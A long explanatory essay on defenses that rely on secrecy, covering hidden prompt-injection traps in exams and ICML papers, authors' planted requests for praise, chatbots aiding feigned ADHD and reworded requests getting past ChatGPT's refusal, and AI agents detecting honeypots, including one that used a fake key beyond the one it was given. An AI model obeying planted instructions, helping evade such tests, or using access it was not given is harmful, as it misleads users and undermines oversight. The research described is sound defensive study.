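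Two of Gibson's students contested their marks. The Korean journalist 설 (2026) reports in *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* that Gibson corrected one mark after the student showed that the device was in dark mode. The report is unclear about what the student saw, but dark mode usually puts light letters on a dark background, which can make white text visible. If the correction was right, one of the 32 accusations was false, or about 3%, which is a high rate for evidence that can fail a student.

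ICML's figure of 0.0001 covers only the chance that the phrases appear by coincidence. A blind reviewer who heard an instruction to include two phrases might reasonably think it came from the conference, and if they followed it, their review would look just like one written by a model. The human check might not catch this mistake, because such a review need not mention hidden text. A teacher or organizer should therefore ask how the phrase got there before punishing anyone. Gibson invited objections and showed students where the hidden text was.

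### The same trick used to ask for praise

In June 2025, people discovered that some researchers had posted papers online with hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to give only a positive review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons an author might hide text in a paper: to stop a model from reviewing it, to prove that a reviewer used a model, or to obtain a favorable review. An author can use the same technique for all three by changing only the wording of the hidden text.

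In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) measured how well requests for praise work. Ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to another conference. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini gave 54% of the papers a score that favored acceptance. That share rose to 100% with a planted request for high scores and fell to zero with a request for low scores. Human reviewers had given favorable scores 43% of the time. Some models barely reacted to the requests, but they also often failed to fill in the review form correctly. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate.

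Not every request succeeds. Collu and colleagues took one from a real paper and tested it on GPT-4o, using two rejected papers and five reviews of each. The average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. The test was very small, and the scores had little room to rise. Their own, more carefully written instructions generally worked on the models they tried.

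These requests for praise get the author a better score and put honest authors at a disadvantage. Keuper notes that some commentators call them self-defense because they affect only reviewers who hand their work to a model. But an author who only wanted to expose such reviewers could plant a harmless phrase, as ICML did.

### Obey, ignore or tell

An assistant that finds a hidden instruction can obey it, ignore it without comment, or tell the user about it. The consequences depend on who wrote the instruction.

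| What the assistant does | A teacher's or organizer's trap | An author's request for praise |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | The trap works, on permitted users as well as forbidden ones | The reviewer gets a biased review and may not know it |
| Ignores it silently | The trap fails, and the user never hears of it | The request fails, but the author can try again elsewhere |
| Tells the user | The trap fails if the user reads the warning | The request fails, and the reviewer can report the author |

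ICML would presumably want a model to obey the organizers' two phrases and ignore an author's request for praise in the same PDF. The model has no reliable way to do this, because anyone can claim in white letters to be a conference organizer, and the model receives the user's request and the document as one combined text, as Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *ChatGPT*.

A rule that models should obey hidden instructions only when they look harmless would still be risky, because harmless-looking requests can have serious effects. Hundreds of researchers lost their papers over two innocuous phrases. An attacker could also exploit the rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a web page containing an instruction for any language model reading it to add a "Read more" link to its answer. The assistant should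 leave the link out because it may lead the user to a malicious site.

The document's rule is that quoted text, attached files and the results of web searches have no authority by default. The assistant should treat any instructions in them as information about the document, not as something to carry out. The user can give such text authority, for example by asking the assistant to follow the guidelines in a file. Even then, the assistant has to judge what the user intended:

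- It should ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task.
- It should follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk.
- It should ask about those that the user may have intended but that could do serious harm.
- In other cases, it should make its best guess and say plainly that it has done so.

Under this rule, an OpenAI model reviewing an attached ICML paper should not add the two phrases, since the reviewer asked for a review and gave the paper no authority. A student's pasted exam question is harder because the hidden line is in the student's own message, without quotation marks, and looks as if the student typed it. OpenAI tells the assistant to work out which parts of such a message came from elsewhere, especially if the user may not have noticed an instruction. In one example, a user pastes an article that ends with a request to search the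 user's email and forward private information. The assistant does the rest of the task, points out the odd request, and asks whether the user wants it carried out.

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still called it the company's formal framework for model behavior. If models came to follow the rule reliably, hidden instructions would catch far fewer people. Developers have strong reasons to want models to follow it, whatever they think of cheating, because a model that obeys hidden text from a teacher is likely to obey hidden text from a thief too.

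### The teacher's case and the user's case

Teachers turned to these traps because they had few other ways to prove that a student had used AI. Gibson told the New York Sun, "I just got tired of reading AI responses" (Funk, 2026, *History Professor Sneaks Hidden Text Into Assignment*). Teague found that plagiarism detectors were very bad at recognizing machine-written work. A planted phrase is more specific evidence than a suspicious style, and it does little harm to people who do their own work and never see it. ICML's reviewers had also made an explicit promise, partly to protect authors who did not want their unpublished papers given to a model. On this view, an assistant that reveals the trap helps rule-breakers at the expense of everyone else.

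One reason to side with the user is that many people who encounter a hidden instruction are breaking no rule. ICML hid instructions in every paper, including those sent to reviewers under Policy B, who were allowed to give the PDF to a suitable model and ask it questions. ICML did not act on the telltale phrases when they appeared in these reviewers' reviews, but a model that obeyed could still have added two irrelevant phrases to a review it was only meant to polish. Tassoni's students were allowed to use AI as long as they said so. People also cannot rely on an assistant that secretly changes their work because a stranger asked it to.

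The argument from the user's side is the stronger one against obeying the hidden text, and it also favors telling the user over staying silent. A user who knows about the text can report a dishonest author, ask a teacher whether an odd requirement is real, or realize that the teacher has forbidden AI. The Tassoni hearings show why silence is not enough. An assistant that simplifies an assignment needs to either leave out the hidden requirement or say that it was hidden, because otherwise the student may follow it in good faith.

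The warning does help some cheats, who can then leave the phrase out, but perhaps fewer than teachers fear. ChatGPT apparently asked Teague's students whether it should include Marxism, and they all said yes. One explained, "I thought it sounded smart." Those students weren't told that the request was hidden, and a clear warning would have alerted more of them. Still, a student who copies the assistant's whole reply without reading it may hand in the warning too.

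Publicity might also deter people, just as decoys in a computer network can deter intruders who know it contains some. Teague gave the students who had used AI another assignment instead of punishing them, and hid a second trap in it. Thirty-six students completed the assignment, and Teague found that one had used AI. The others may have decided to do their own work or learned to check for hidden text.

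The teacher's argument is stronger when a user wants help with the deception itself. If a reviewer says that the conference has forbidden AI and asks for a review that hides the use of AI, the assistant should decline to write it. It can offer to explain the conference's policy or suggest that the reviewer ask the organizers for more time. It doesn't need to report the reviewer, and OpenAI's document forbids its models to act as enforcers of laws or morality.

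An AI assistant should answer directly when a student merely asks whether teachers hide instructions in assignments. According to Teague, the trick has appeared in an episode of *The Simpsons*, and he suspects that it has already stopped being useful. Cheats would learn almost nothing from having it confirmed, but a student who uses a screen reader would learn that a strange instruction may not be meant for people and that it is safest to ask the teacher.

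Teachers can also use methods that need no secret. They can state the rule on AI in plain view, where an assistant will also read it and can remind the student of it. A visible rule will not stop a determined cheat, but unlike hidden text, it does not mislead anyone who uses a screen reader. Tassoni changed the assignment after concluding that its detailed outline encouraged predictable, machine-written answers. Tassoni now accepts that students may use AI and asks them to describe how they worked with it, other people and the course readings, but admits that a model could invent this account too.

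## Psychological tests that detect feigned illness

A teacher's hidden instruction fails with students who know to look for it. Psychologists' tests for feigned illness also depend on test-takers not knowing what to look for, and a mistake can deprive a sick person of treatment or income.

Ordinary tests of memory and attention are valid only if the person tries. Someone with a brain injury and someone pretending to have one can both score badly, so the score alone may not distinguish them. Psychologists therefore add performance validity tests. These look hard, but people with real impairment usually pass them, so failure suggests feigning. Some are separate tasks, and others are calculated from the results of an ordinary test. Symptom validity tests serve the same purpose for questionnaires and are used to identify answers that real patients seldom give.

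These tests use a task that looks harder than it is, so people who feign illness overestimate how badly a real patient would do on it. Someone who knew which task was the check, and how real patients do on it, would not make that mistake. This is a secret method because psychologists everywhere give the same test, so a leak in one court case weakens it in every other.

Swire's three factors suggest that such a secret could last. Most people take few of these assessments, learn little from each about which task was the check, and seldom share what they learn. Lawyers are the exception, because they see many clients and can pass on what they learn. According to *Protecting Test Secure Information* (2024), an article in the American Board of Professional Psychology's newsletter, several surveys have found lawyers willing to coach clients before psychological testing.

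### Who may see the tests

Psychologists use validity tests where a diagnosis can bring money, medication or a lighter sentence. Typical cases are injury claims, disability benefit applications and criminal trials in which the defendant pleads insanity. Universities face a smaller version of the problem, since students may feign attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to get stimulant drugs or exam accommodations.

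The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to "make reasonable efforts to maintain the integrity and security of test materials", as far as law and contracts allow. Professional bodies disagree about what this means in court. Organizations of neuropsychologists, who test how brain conditions affect thinking, take the stricter view, which *Protecting Test Secure Information* defends. They want only psychologists to see the tests, manuals and answer sheets, and they oppose recording an examination or letting anyone else watch it. They do not trust a judge's protective order to limit who sees the materials and how they are used, because digital copies spread quickly, courts rarely punish breaches, and lawyers who see a test can profit by coaching later clients. The article adds that the legal profession treats the security of its own entrance exams as paramount.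 It also acknowledges that some specialists would give lawyers all the test materials.

Forensic psychologists, who work for courts, accept more disclosure. The American Academy of Forensic Psychology's *Balancing Test Security and Discovery Rules in Forensic Psychological Practice* (2024) notes that due process can require psychologists to hand over test materials. The academy considers it ethical to comply if a protective order or another arrangement prevents public distribution.

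In Swire's table, a validity test looks much like a military secret, because psychologists are a known group who can share information among themselves, and telling the public would not help them repair the test. But unlike an army's enemy, a person suspected of feigning is owed a fair hearing in court. The neuropsychologists' organizations answer that the person's lawyer should hire another psychologist to examine the materials. This protects the test, but only people who can pay for an expert get a real chance to challenge it.

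The stricter view has gained some support. In February 2025, the APA's governing council passed a resolution on protecting test security, according to Cashel and Hupp's *Update from SCCAP Representatives to APA Council*. The next month, the National Academy of Neuropsychology urged its members to ask for a rule limiting test materials to licensed psychologists (*APA Ethics Code Revision March 2025*, 2025). The APA was still revising its draft ethics code that August, according to the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025).

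### Coaching about symptoms and coaching about tests

People who successfully feign an illness do not usually report it, so researchers study volunteers. They ask some healthy people to do their best on validity tests and others to feign, give some of the feigners advice, and count how many the tests catch. These volunteers have less to gain than a real claimant and usually less time to prepare, so the detection rates may not apply to real cases.

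The advice comes in two kinds. Symptom coaching describes the illness, as any medical website does. Test coaching warns that some tasks are designed to detect feigning and gives hints for handling them.

Learning a disorder's symptoms seems to help people little in feigning it. *The effects of symptom information coaching on the feigning of adult ADHD* (2017) compared students who had learned about the symptoms with students who had no extra information, and found no significant difference in how well they feigned the disorder. An earlier study of memory loss, *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, similarly reports that, on most measures, feigners who knew the common symptoms of brain injury were relatively easy to detect, as were those who knew nothing. But feigners who had also received test coaching were "quite successful in passing the tests".

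Test coaching does not always work, however. *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test* describes a new task for detecting feigned ADHD. The researchers randomly assigned 268 students to do their best, feign without advice, feign after symptom coaching or feign after test coaching. All three feigning groups made more errors than real patients. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither kind of coaching made a significant difference. This may be because general hints about validity tests do not help people recognize a new one.

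These results suggest that an assistant can freely describe what ADHD or a concussion feels like, since the person asking may be ill and the answer gives a feigner little advantage. Most of the risk comes from details about particular tests, which few patients need before an examination.

### Volunteers who prepared with ChatGPT

An assistant can supply both kinds of coaching at once. For *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, Fuermaier and Niesten (2025) collected questions from 22 students about feigning ADHD, put them to ChatGPT and condensed the answers into an information sheet. They then randomly divided 110 other students into three groups. Forty-two answered honestly, 35 feigned ADHD after reading about its symptoms, and 33 feigned it with the ChatGPT sheet. All 110 took a clinical assessment with questionnaires and tests of attention and memory.

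The students with the ChatGPT sheet feigned more convincingly than those who knew only the symptoms, and the assessment detected fewer of them. The differences were small to medium. Fuermaier and Niesten call this a significant threat to such assessments and advise researchers and clinicians to be careful about sharing example questions and scoring methods. But other psychologists need published details to judge whether a test is any good.

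Two master's theses that Fuermaier supervised used the same approach and reported exact detection rates. *Can ChatGPT Help Students Feign ADHD?* (Bigeng, 2025) tested 122 students, and *The Role of AI-Consultation in Malingering Detection during ADHD Assessments* (Bensink, 2025) tested 92.

| Study and type of check | Feigners detected after symptom coaching | Feigners detected after ChatGPT coaching |
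|---|---|---|
| Bigeng, first questionnaire check | 19% | 12.5% |
| Bigeng, second questionnaire check | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Bigeng, performance check | 64.3% | 65% |
| Bensink, two performance checks | 75.6% | 73.3% |

ChatGPT's advice seems to have helped students answer questionnaires but not pass performance tests. The largest gap in the table comes from 16 of 42 students in one group and 7 of 40 in the other, so a larger study could easily change it. The students in Bigeng's study who had ChatGPT's advice did not feel they had feigned any better than the others did.

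Fuermaier and Niesten found that the ChatGPT sheet also made some difference to cognitive performance, so performance tests seem less exposed than questionnaires but not immune. All three studies come from closely connected researchers and concern one disorder. The students also received a finished document. A student who could question an assistant for an evening might learn more, or might be put off by its refusals. No group prepared with a search engine, so the studies cannot show how much ChatGPT added to what students could have found without it.

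### What the chatbots disclosed

Lavigne, Rios and Davis (2024), in *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?*, questioned ChatGPT and Google's Bard, now called Gemini, in 2023 and again in 2024. One set of questions began with neuropsychological examinations in general and followed up on the chatbot's answers, while the other asked outright how to feign or cheat. The researchers rated each answer for accuracy, and rated those that were not wrong for the threat they posed to the tests.

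| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 35–42% | 16–28% |
| Answers posing a moderate or high threat | 24–41% | 17–31% |

ChatGPT gave more answers that threatened the tests than Bard did. From 2023 to 2024, ChatGPT became more accurate but its threat to the tests stayed about the same, while Bard changed little in either respect. Both chatbots raised ethical objections when asked how to feign illness, more strongly in 2024. Lavigne and colleagues still concluded that chatbots may threaten the tests more than search engines do, because people can ask questions in everyday language and get a lot of information in reply.

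ChatGPT sometimes objected to feigning illness but helped with it anyway. In *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering* (2025), psychiatrists asked ChatGPT 3.5 about psychosis and the insanity defense. Three of them rated its answers to 15 factual questions, each asked five times, and 80% of the ratings were "accurate". ChatGPT refused to write a dialogue to help a defendant fake an illness, but when the researchers asked for a similar dialogue in different words, it warned against feigning and then wrote one.

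The psychiatrists did not ask about validity tests, and no volunteer tried to use the answers. They also had reasons to doubt that a script would be enough. ChatGPT described individual symptoms well but could not combine them into a convincing portrayal of a patient. A defendant would also have to keep the story consistent across interviews and with evidence the chatbot had not been given, such as video of the crime, so a false account might be detected.

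The models in both studies are now far out of date. Newer models know more and can sustain a longer role-play, but they may also refuse more consistently, so these figures are a poor guide to what an assistant would disclose in late 2026.

### The inkblots on Wikipedia

Psychologists argued about disclosing test materials long before chatbots existed. The Rorschach test consists of ten inkblots that the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published in 1921. The psychologist asks what the person sees in each one and compares the answers with those of earlier patients and healthy people. The test depends on people coming to it unprepared, as validity tests do, although it is not a validity test and has no right answers.

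In 2009, Wikipedia's editors were arguing over whether the article on the Rorschach test should show even one inkblot. James Heilman, a Canadian doctor, thought the argument absurd and posted all ten. Cohen (2009) reported in *A Rorschach cheat sheet on Wikipedia?* that the article also listed common responses to each. Some editors removed the images and others put them back, until administrators restricted editing with the inkblots still on the page.

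Bruce Smith, the president of an international Rorschach society, said that the more widely test materials spread, "the more possibility there is to game it". He saw a danger that the results would become meaningless, since nobody could tell a spontaneous answer from a prepared one. He did not expect a coached person to trick a psychologist into a chosen diagnosis.

According to The Independent's *What do you see here?*, Heilman thought the dispute was about control and compared the demands for removal to Chinese government censorship. The inkblots had already appeared on other websites, so anyone determined to cheat could have found them. But Wikipedia showed them to many people who had never thought of looking. The Kia thefts later showed how much difference a wider audience can make, though few Wikipedia readers had a Rorschach test to prepare for.

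Scientific American's *Answers to the Rorschach Test Revealed* reports that Heilman also compared the inkblots to the standard eye chart, which Wikipedia showed and nobody had removed, even though a driver could memorize it to pass a sight test. The comparison is weak because an optician can rearrange the letters and the chart will work almost as well. The order of the letters is something like a key, which is easy to change. New inkblots would be easy to make too, but, as Big Think explains, the decades of data that psychologists use to interpret the answers come from the original ten.

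*How dangerous is Wikipedia?* later tested the psychologists' fear by having 86 people take the Rorschach test twice, the second time trying to make a good impression. Before the second test, 44 studied the Wikipedia material and 42 did not. Those who studied it gave answers that fitted the shapes of the blots significantly better, but studying it had no significant effect on most other measures. Trying to make a good impression changed several scores in both groups.

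On this evidence, Wikipedia damaged one measure but did not make the test meaningless. The result applies to people who want to appear healthy, for example in a child custody dispute, and may not hold for people who want to appear ill. The test also had problems that keeping the inkblots off Wikipedia would not have solved. Big Think mentions a review that found the test connected with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but not with several other serious conditions.

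### Why a disclosed test is slow to replace

The Mind Hacks blog post *Rorschach and awe* (2009) argues that keeping tests secret is bound to fail in the internet age because one serious breach is enough to expose them. It calls for tests that still work when people know about them, but acknowledges that validating these would take a huge research effort.

Most of that effort goes into norms, the results from known groups that tell a psychologist what a score means. For a validity test, researchers have to test healthy people, people with the real condition, and people feigning it. They then set the pass mark so that few real patients fall below it, and check it on new people. Developing the embedded figures test took 51 adults with ADHD, 52 healthy people of similar background and the 268 students, then another 11 patients and 17 experienced clinicians.

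Even a study of that size leaves a wide margin of error. If 5 out of 57 patients fail a check, the failure rate in the sample is about 9%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 19%. With ten times as many patients and the same failure rate, the range would narrow to about 7% to 11%. A test for several conditions needs enough patients with each. *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology* also notes that validity tests still need checking among people who do not speak English.

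A new test may also be worse than the one it replaces. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* (Omer and Braw, 2021) describes a task designed so that people would be less likely to recognize it as a validity test. The task uses patterns instead of words, which should make it easier to use across cultures. In two experiments with 67 and 77 people, it distinguished feigners from honest volunteers, but somewhat less accurately than an established test.

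An assistant could probably invent a dozen such tasks in an afternoon, but psychologists cannot interpret the results of a new test until researchers have tried it on enough patients. Until then, psychologists have to choose between the new test and one that some people already know about. Disclosure therefore does lasting damage to these tests, whereas a software maker can often repair a disclosed flaw within months.

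### Honest people who fail

Some real patients fail validity tests. *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* compared 57 adults with ADHD, 60 people without it and 151 volunteers told to feign it. The researchers set the pass mark for each check so that no more than 10% of the real patients would fail it. Individual checks caught between 0% and 65% of the feigners.

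With such error rates, most of the people who fail a check can be honest. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a disability benefit and 100 of them are feigning. The check catches 65 of the feigners and wrongly fails 10% of the 900 honest applicants, or 90 people. Of the 155 people who fail, 58% are honest.

Now suppose that advice about the test spreads and the test catches only 30 feigners. It still fails 90 honest applicants, because they never looked for advice, and they now make up 75% of those who fail. The leak therefore harms honest people too, because an examiner who doesn't know about it will go on treating failure as strong evidence of feigning.

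Psychologists can reduce this danger by requiring poor results on several checks. In the ADHD study, a pattern of several very poor results identified about 58% of the feigners and was rare among real patients. If 2% of the honest applicants in the example showed such a pattern, 18 of them would fail along with 58 feigners, and honest applicants' share of the failures would drop to 24%. That share is still too high for the result to settle a case without other evidence. A person can also have a real illness and exaggerate it, so failing does not prove that someone is well.

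### What an assistant can tell a patient

Someone might write, "I have an assessment for my disability claim next week. How will they decide whether I'm telling the truth?" The assistant can say that such assessments usually include interviews, questionnaires and tests of memory and attention, and that checks on effort are routine and do not mean the examiner suspects anything. It can advise the person to try hard on every task and answer truthfully, which no one can do while feigning, and to tell the examiner about pain, poor sleep, medication or difficulty with the language.

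The assistant should not say which tasks check for feigning, how psychologists score them or how real patients do on them. Honest people can do their best without these details, and knowing the details might make them watch their own performance. The assistant also should not decide whether to answer based on how a question is phrased. Refusing a request that contains the word "fake" achieves little if the assistant gives the same information to someone who leaves the word out.

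People whom a psychologist has already labeled as feigning have a stronger claim to information. Even under the strict rules that NAN supports, they could have their scores, the written report and the examiner's notes. An assistant can explain these and suggest questions for the examiner, such as whether the conclusion depended on a single check, whether anyone has validated that check for people with the same condition and first language, and what other explanations the examiner considered. The assistant can also explain that real patients sometimes fail these checks, which helps an honest person challenge the result without helping a feigner pass.

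A person who cannot afford an expert may need to know exactly how a test works to show that it misjudged them, and someone preparing to feign could give the same reason for asking. The assistant can suggest contacting legal aid and asking the court to appoint a second psychologist, who could examine the materials without making them public. If neither is available, withholding the details protects the test but makes it harder for a person it misjudged to challenge the result.

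## Decoys and hidden trackers: defenses that can gain from being known

Psychologists have good reason to say little about their tests for feigned illness, but a company with decoys on its computer network may benefit from telling people it has them. A decoy is a fake computer, file or account placed so that an intruder who touches it wastes time or is noticed. The company can reveal that it uses decoys while keeping secret which computers, files and accounts are fake. Intruders who know only that there are decoys have to suspect everything they find, including the real machines.

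The hidden instructions that catch undeclared AI use do not have this advantage. A reviewer who has heard of them can search the file in private before doing anything risky. An intruder, by contrast, usually has to contact a computer to find out whether it is real, and that contact may raise the alarm.

### How decoys catch intruders

A fake computer, often called a honeypot, imitates the services of a real one. Nobody has any work to do on it, so anyone who connects to it is either there by mistake or doing something they shouldn't. A company can also plant a fake password or access key and watch for attempts to use it. Ghifiardi (2026) explains in *Optional Traps* that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is a strong sign of misuse.

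The owner can move decoys, as with the covered pits in Swire's garden, so that a returning intruder's visit is more like a first-time attack.

### Attackers who expected decoys

The best evidence on what a warning does comes from an experiment with professional penetration testers, who break into networks with the owners' permission. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that 139 testers each spent a day attacking a simulated company network. The analysis covers 123 of them, because problems with two sessions ruled out 15 people and one more did not meet the entry criteria.

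Each tester attacked a separate copy of the same network, which had 50 real computers. Some copies also had 50 decoys. These looked like real computers in a scan, but every attempt to break into them failed. Some testers' instructions included the sentence "There may be deception on the network." The researchers randomly assigned testers to one of four conditions and recorded their keystrokes, screens, network traffic and written reports.

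| Condition | Testers analyzed | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts for one well-known exploit used on real computers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Testers who faced the decoys reported significantly fewer successful attacks, and 52% of their commands that included a network address included a decoy's address. Every one of these testers set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real computer, so a defender watching the alarms would have had time to respond.

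In the two groups that faced decoys, warned testers set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned testers. They also aimed a common attack tool at twice as many decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one tester admitted to wasting a lot of time on this. But only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned ones. The warning apparently made people touch more decoys but do less with each.

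Only one tester correctly identified any decoys. That tester had been warned, and also mistook several real computers for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

Not warning testers about the decoys also had an advantage, because those testers tended to blame themselves or their tools when an attack failed, and tried again. They got about 3,000 failure messages for the well-known exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group.

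Where there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect. Warned testers reported fewer successes, though, and some blamed deception that did not exist, including one who wrote, "This network was filled with deception." The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy, and that the mistakes and oddities in a real one would give people more to be suspicious about. For now, the results only weakly support announcing decoys without installing any.

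Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them, but their evidence is mixed. They tested many measures and left out comparisons that showed no significant difference, so the pattern may look more consistent than it was. They also sometimes compared testers who had both decoys and a warning with testers who had neither, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference. The experiment better supports a more modest conclusion, that a vague warning did not stop the decoys from working. The testers also had only a day and risked nothing, whereas a real intruder might spend weeks checking for traps or might leave at once.

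The warning did not say what kind of deception there was. The researchers expect that naming the product, the part of the network it covers or the settings of each decoy would make the deception less effective. Decoys can also work unannounced. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that another form of deception kept people who had not been told about it from completing an assigned task.

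### A tracker that protects other people's cars

Car owners can benefit from the same kind of uncertainty. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car to help track and recover it after a theft, and nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its effect on theft in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. They point out that a visible precaution, such as a deadbolt, may just send criminals to someone without one. A hidden precaution can protect everyone, because criminals cannot tell in advance who has it.

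Suppose that 2% of the cars in a city have a hidden tracker and that a thief steals 50 cars a year at random. The chance that at least one of the 50 has a tracker is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A thief who knows this may steal fewer cars or stop, and most of the cars spared will have no tracker. If every car with a tracker had a window sticker saying so, the thief could avoid those cars and steal the others without being tracked.

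LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by December 1994. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft rates fell after its introduction by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark, and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The decline was smaller outside the central cities.

Some of that fall in car theft may have had other causes. But Ayres and Levitt found that rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation. They estimated that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack benefited society by 15 times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of that benefit, so people who think only of their own car will buy too few.

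This protection depends on thieves having heard of LoJack. A tracker that no thief knew about would help recover stolen cars but would deter nobody. Publicity about the product therefore helps owners, as long as it doesn't reveal which cars have it or where it is hidden. If thieves could quickly find and remove the transmitter, they would have little reason to fear it, and even people who never bought one would lose some protection.

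### What British organizations prefer

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been studying whether decoys could work similarly across a whole country. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots* reported that one of the NCSC's original questions was whether attackers behave differently if they know decoys are in use nationally. The plans included at least 5,000 decoys on the British internet, 20,000 inside organizations' networks, 200,000 in cloud services, and two million fake files, passwords and similar items.

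The NCSC's trials involved 121 organizations and 14 decoy suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of the organizations preferred not to advertise that they use deception. But the NCSC told them there was evidence that attackers lose confidence when they know a company has decoys. The magazine gives no figures for this effect.

The organizations' reluctance makes sense for each of them individually. An announcement might attract people who enjoy a challenge. The NCSC warned that badly configured decoys can miss attacks, create a false sense of security, and let intruders into the network, so a company that is unsure of its decoys has good reason to keep quiet about them.

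A national campaign could avoid most of this problem. If attackers know that many British networks contain decoys, they have some reason to be careful on all of them, and no company has to say whether it is taking part. Companies without decoys might benefit, as car owners without LoJack did. This is only a hope, because the 2021 experiment found no significant benefit from a warning on networks without decoys.

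### Whether AI agents see through decoys

An AI agent does not tire or get frustrated, so results from human testers may not apply to it. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether agents built on three fairly small open models could recognize decoys. The agents attacked the same test networks with the same tools under two prompts. One prompt explained the signs of a decoy, and the other left the agent to interpret what it found.

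The agents recognized 19% of 1,008 decoys with the first prompt and 97% with the second. The signs appeared in nearly every case under both prompts, but the agents seldom interpreted them correctly without the explanation. The explanation also reduced false alarms, in which agents mistook a real service for a decoy, from 4.9% to 0.7% of cases, although the test included only one kind of real service.

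Suppose that an agent enters a network like the one in the human experiment, with 50 real computers and 50 decoys. It rules out every machine it believes to be a decoy and attacks five of the rest at random. The chance that all five are real is about 4% at the first prompt's rates and about 86% at the second's. Uncertainty about which machines are decoys protects the real ones only while intruders can't resolve it, and an agent that knows the signs can resolve most of it.

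An intruder who recognizes a decoy saves time but may still be detected. The agents in *Rouxii* had to examine a decoy to recognize it, and many decoys report any contact. Only someone who knows in advance which machines are fake can avoid them entirely.

Cordeiro and colleagues also tested a plain warning. They asked each agent for its next step, then told it that decoys were present and asked again. After the warning, agents switched to avoiding 23% of the targets they had planned to attack under the first prompt and 40% under the second. Some of these targets were real, so a warning might protect real machines as well. But the agents were answering a questionnaire and might act differently in a live attack.

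Some agents still interact with a decoy after recognizing it. The researchers gave their agents ways to disable decoys or make them report false information. Agents that knew the signs of a decoy chose to go ahead in 655 of 663 cases. An intruder who identifies a decoy can therefore use it to mislead the defender.

Agents can also use partial suspicion to save money. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a limited budget chooses among 20 machines, 8 of them decoys. A separate detector rates how genuine each machine looks, and the agent skips the most suspicious ones. Xie and colleagues report that this helps the agent spend its budget effectively on real machines. A real machine that happens to look like a decoy may therefore be safer.

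Agents without such help still fall for decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defense that moves a visitor to an isolated copy of a web application once the visitor touches a decoy or does something that looks like an attack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 undefended applications but only 5 of 40 with the basic version of this defense. ARTEX, an automated attack program running on a DeepSeek model, went from 20 of 40 to none, though many of its attacks worked against the copy.

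ARTEX also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those reports, it had correctly identified something else as a decoy, so identifying one decoy did not always lead it to identify others. Neither attacker had instructions for detecting deception, and the *Rouxii* results suggest that such instructions could make a large difference. The study did not test whether blocking the same visitors would have worked just as well.

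### Decoys that did not help, and one that caught the wrong agent

An intruder who finds an easier way in has no reason to go near a decoy. In two sessions Ghifiardi ran with a small model, the agent found a real access key the system was leaking, copied the protected records, and never touched the decoys placed elsewhere.

Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a still smaller model. It stole the records in all 20 sessions where the leak remained, but in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had closed the leak or the 20 where a fake key had replaced the real one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but in 19 sessions it also identified the intruder and cut off its access. The human experiment had no such comparison because its researchers deliberately left real weaknesses in the network.

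In another test, an agent doing legitimate work had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the fake one, used it instead, and lost its access. Decoys depend on honest users having no reason to touch them, and an AI agent given the correct key may not stick to it as an honest person would. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with easily reversed measures, such as a 15-minute suspension.

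Developers can reduce this problem by designing agents to use only the access their users have given them, and to report a stray password instead of trying it. Agents should do this even on a network without decoys, because a password that turns out to be real belongs to someone else.

### What an assistant can say about decoys and trackers

An assistant can freely explain what decoys are, how to set them up, and whether to announce them. Defenders need this help, and the NCSC found that organizations new to decoys had trouble getting impartial advice. An intruder who reads the same explanation mainly learns to be suspicious, and in the 2021 experiment suspicion did not help attackers much.

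The assistant should not tell a stranger whether a particular computer, file or password on someone else's network is a decoy. The answer can make the decoy useless, at least against the person asking, and doesn't help its owner. The same applies to where a recovery tracker is hidden in a particular model of car.

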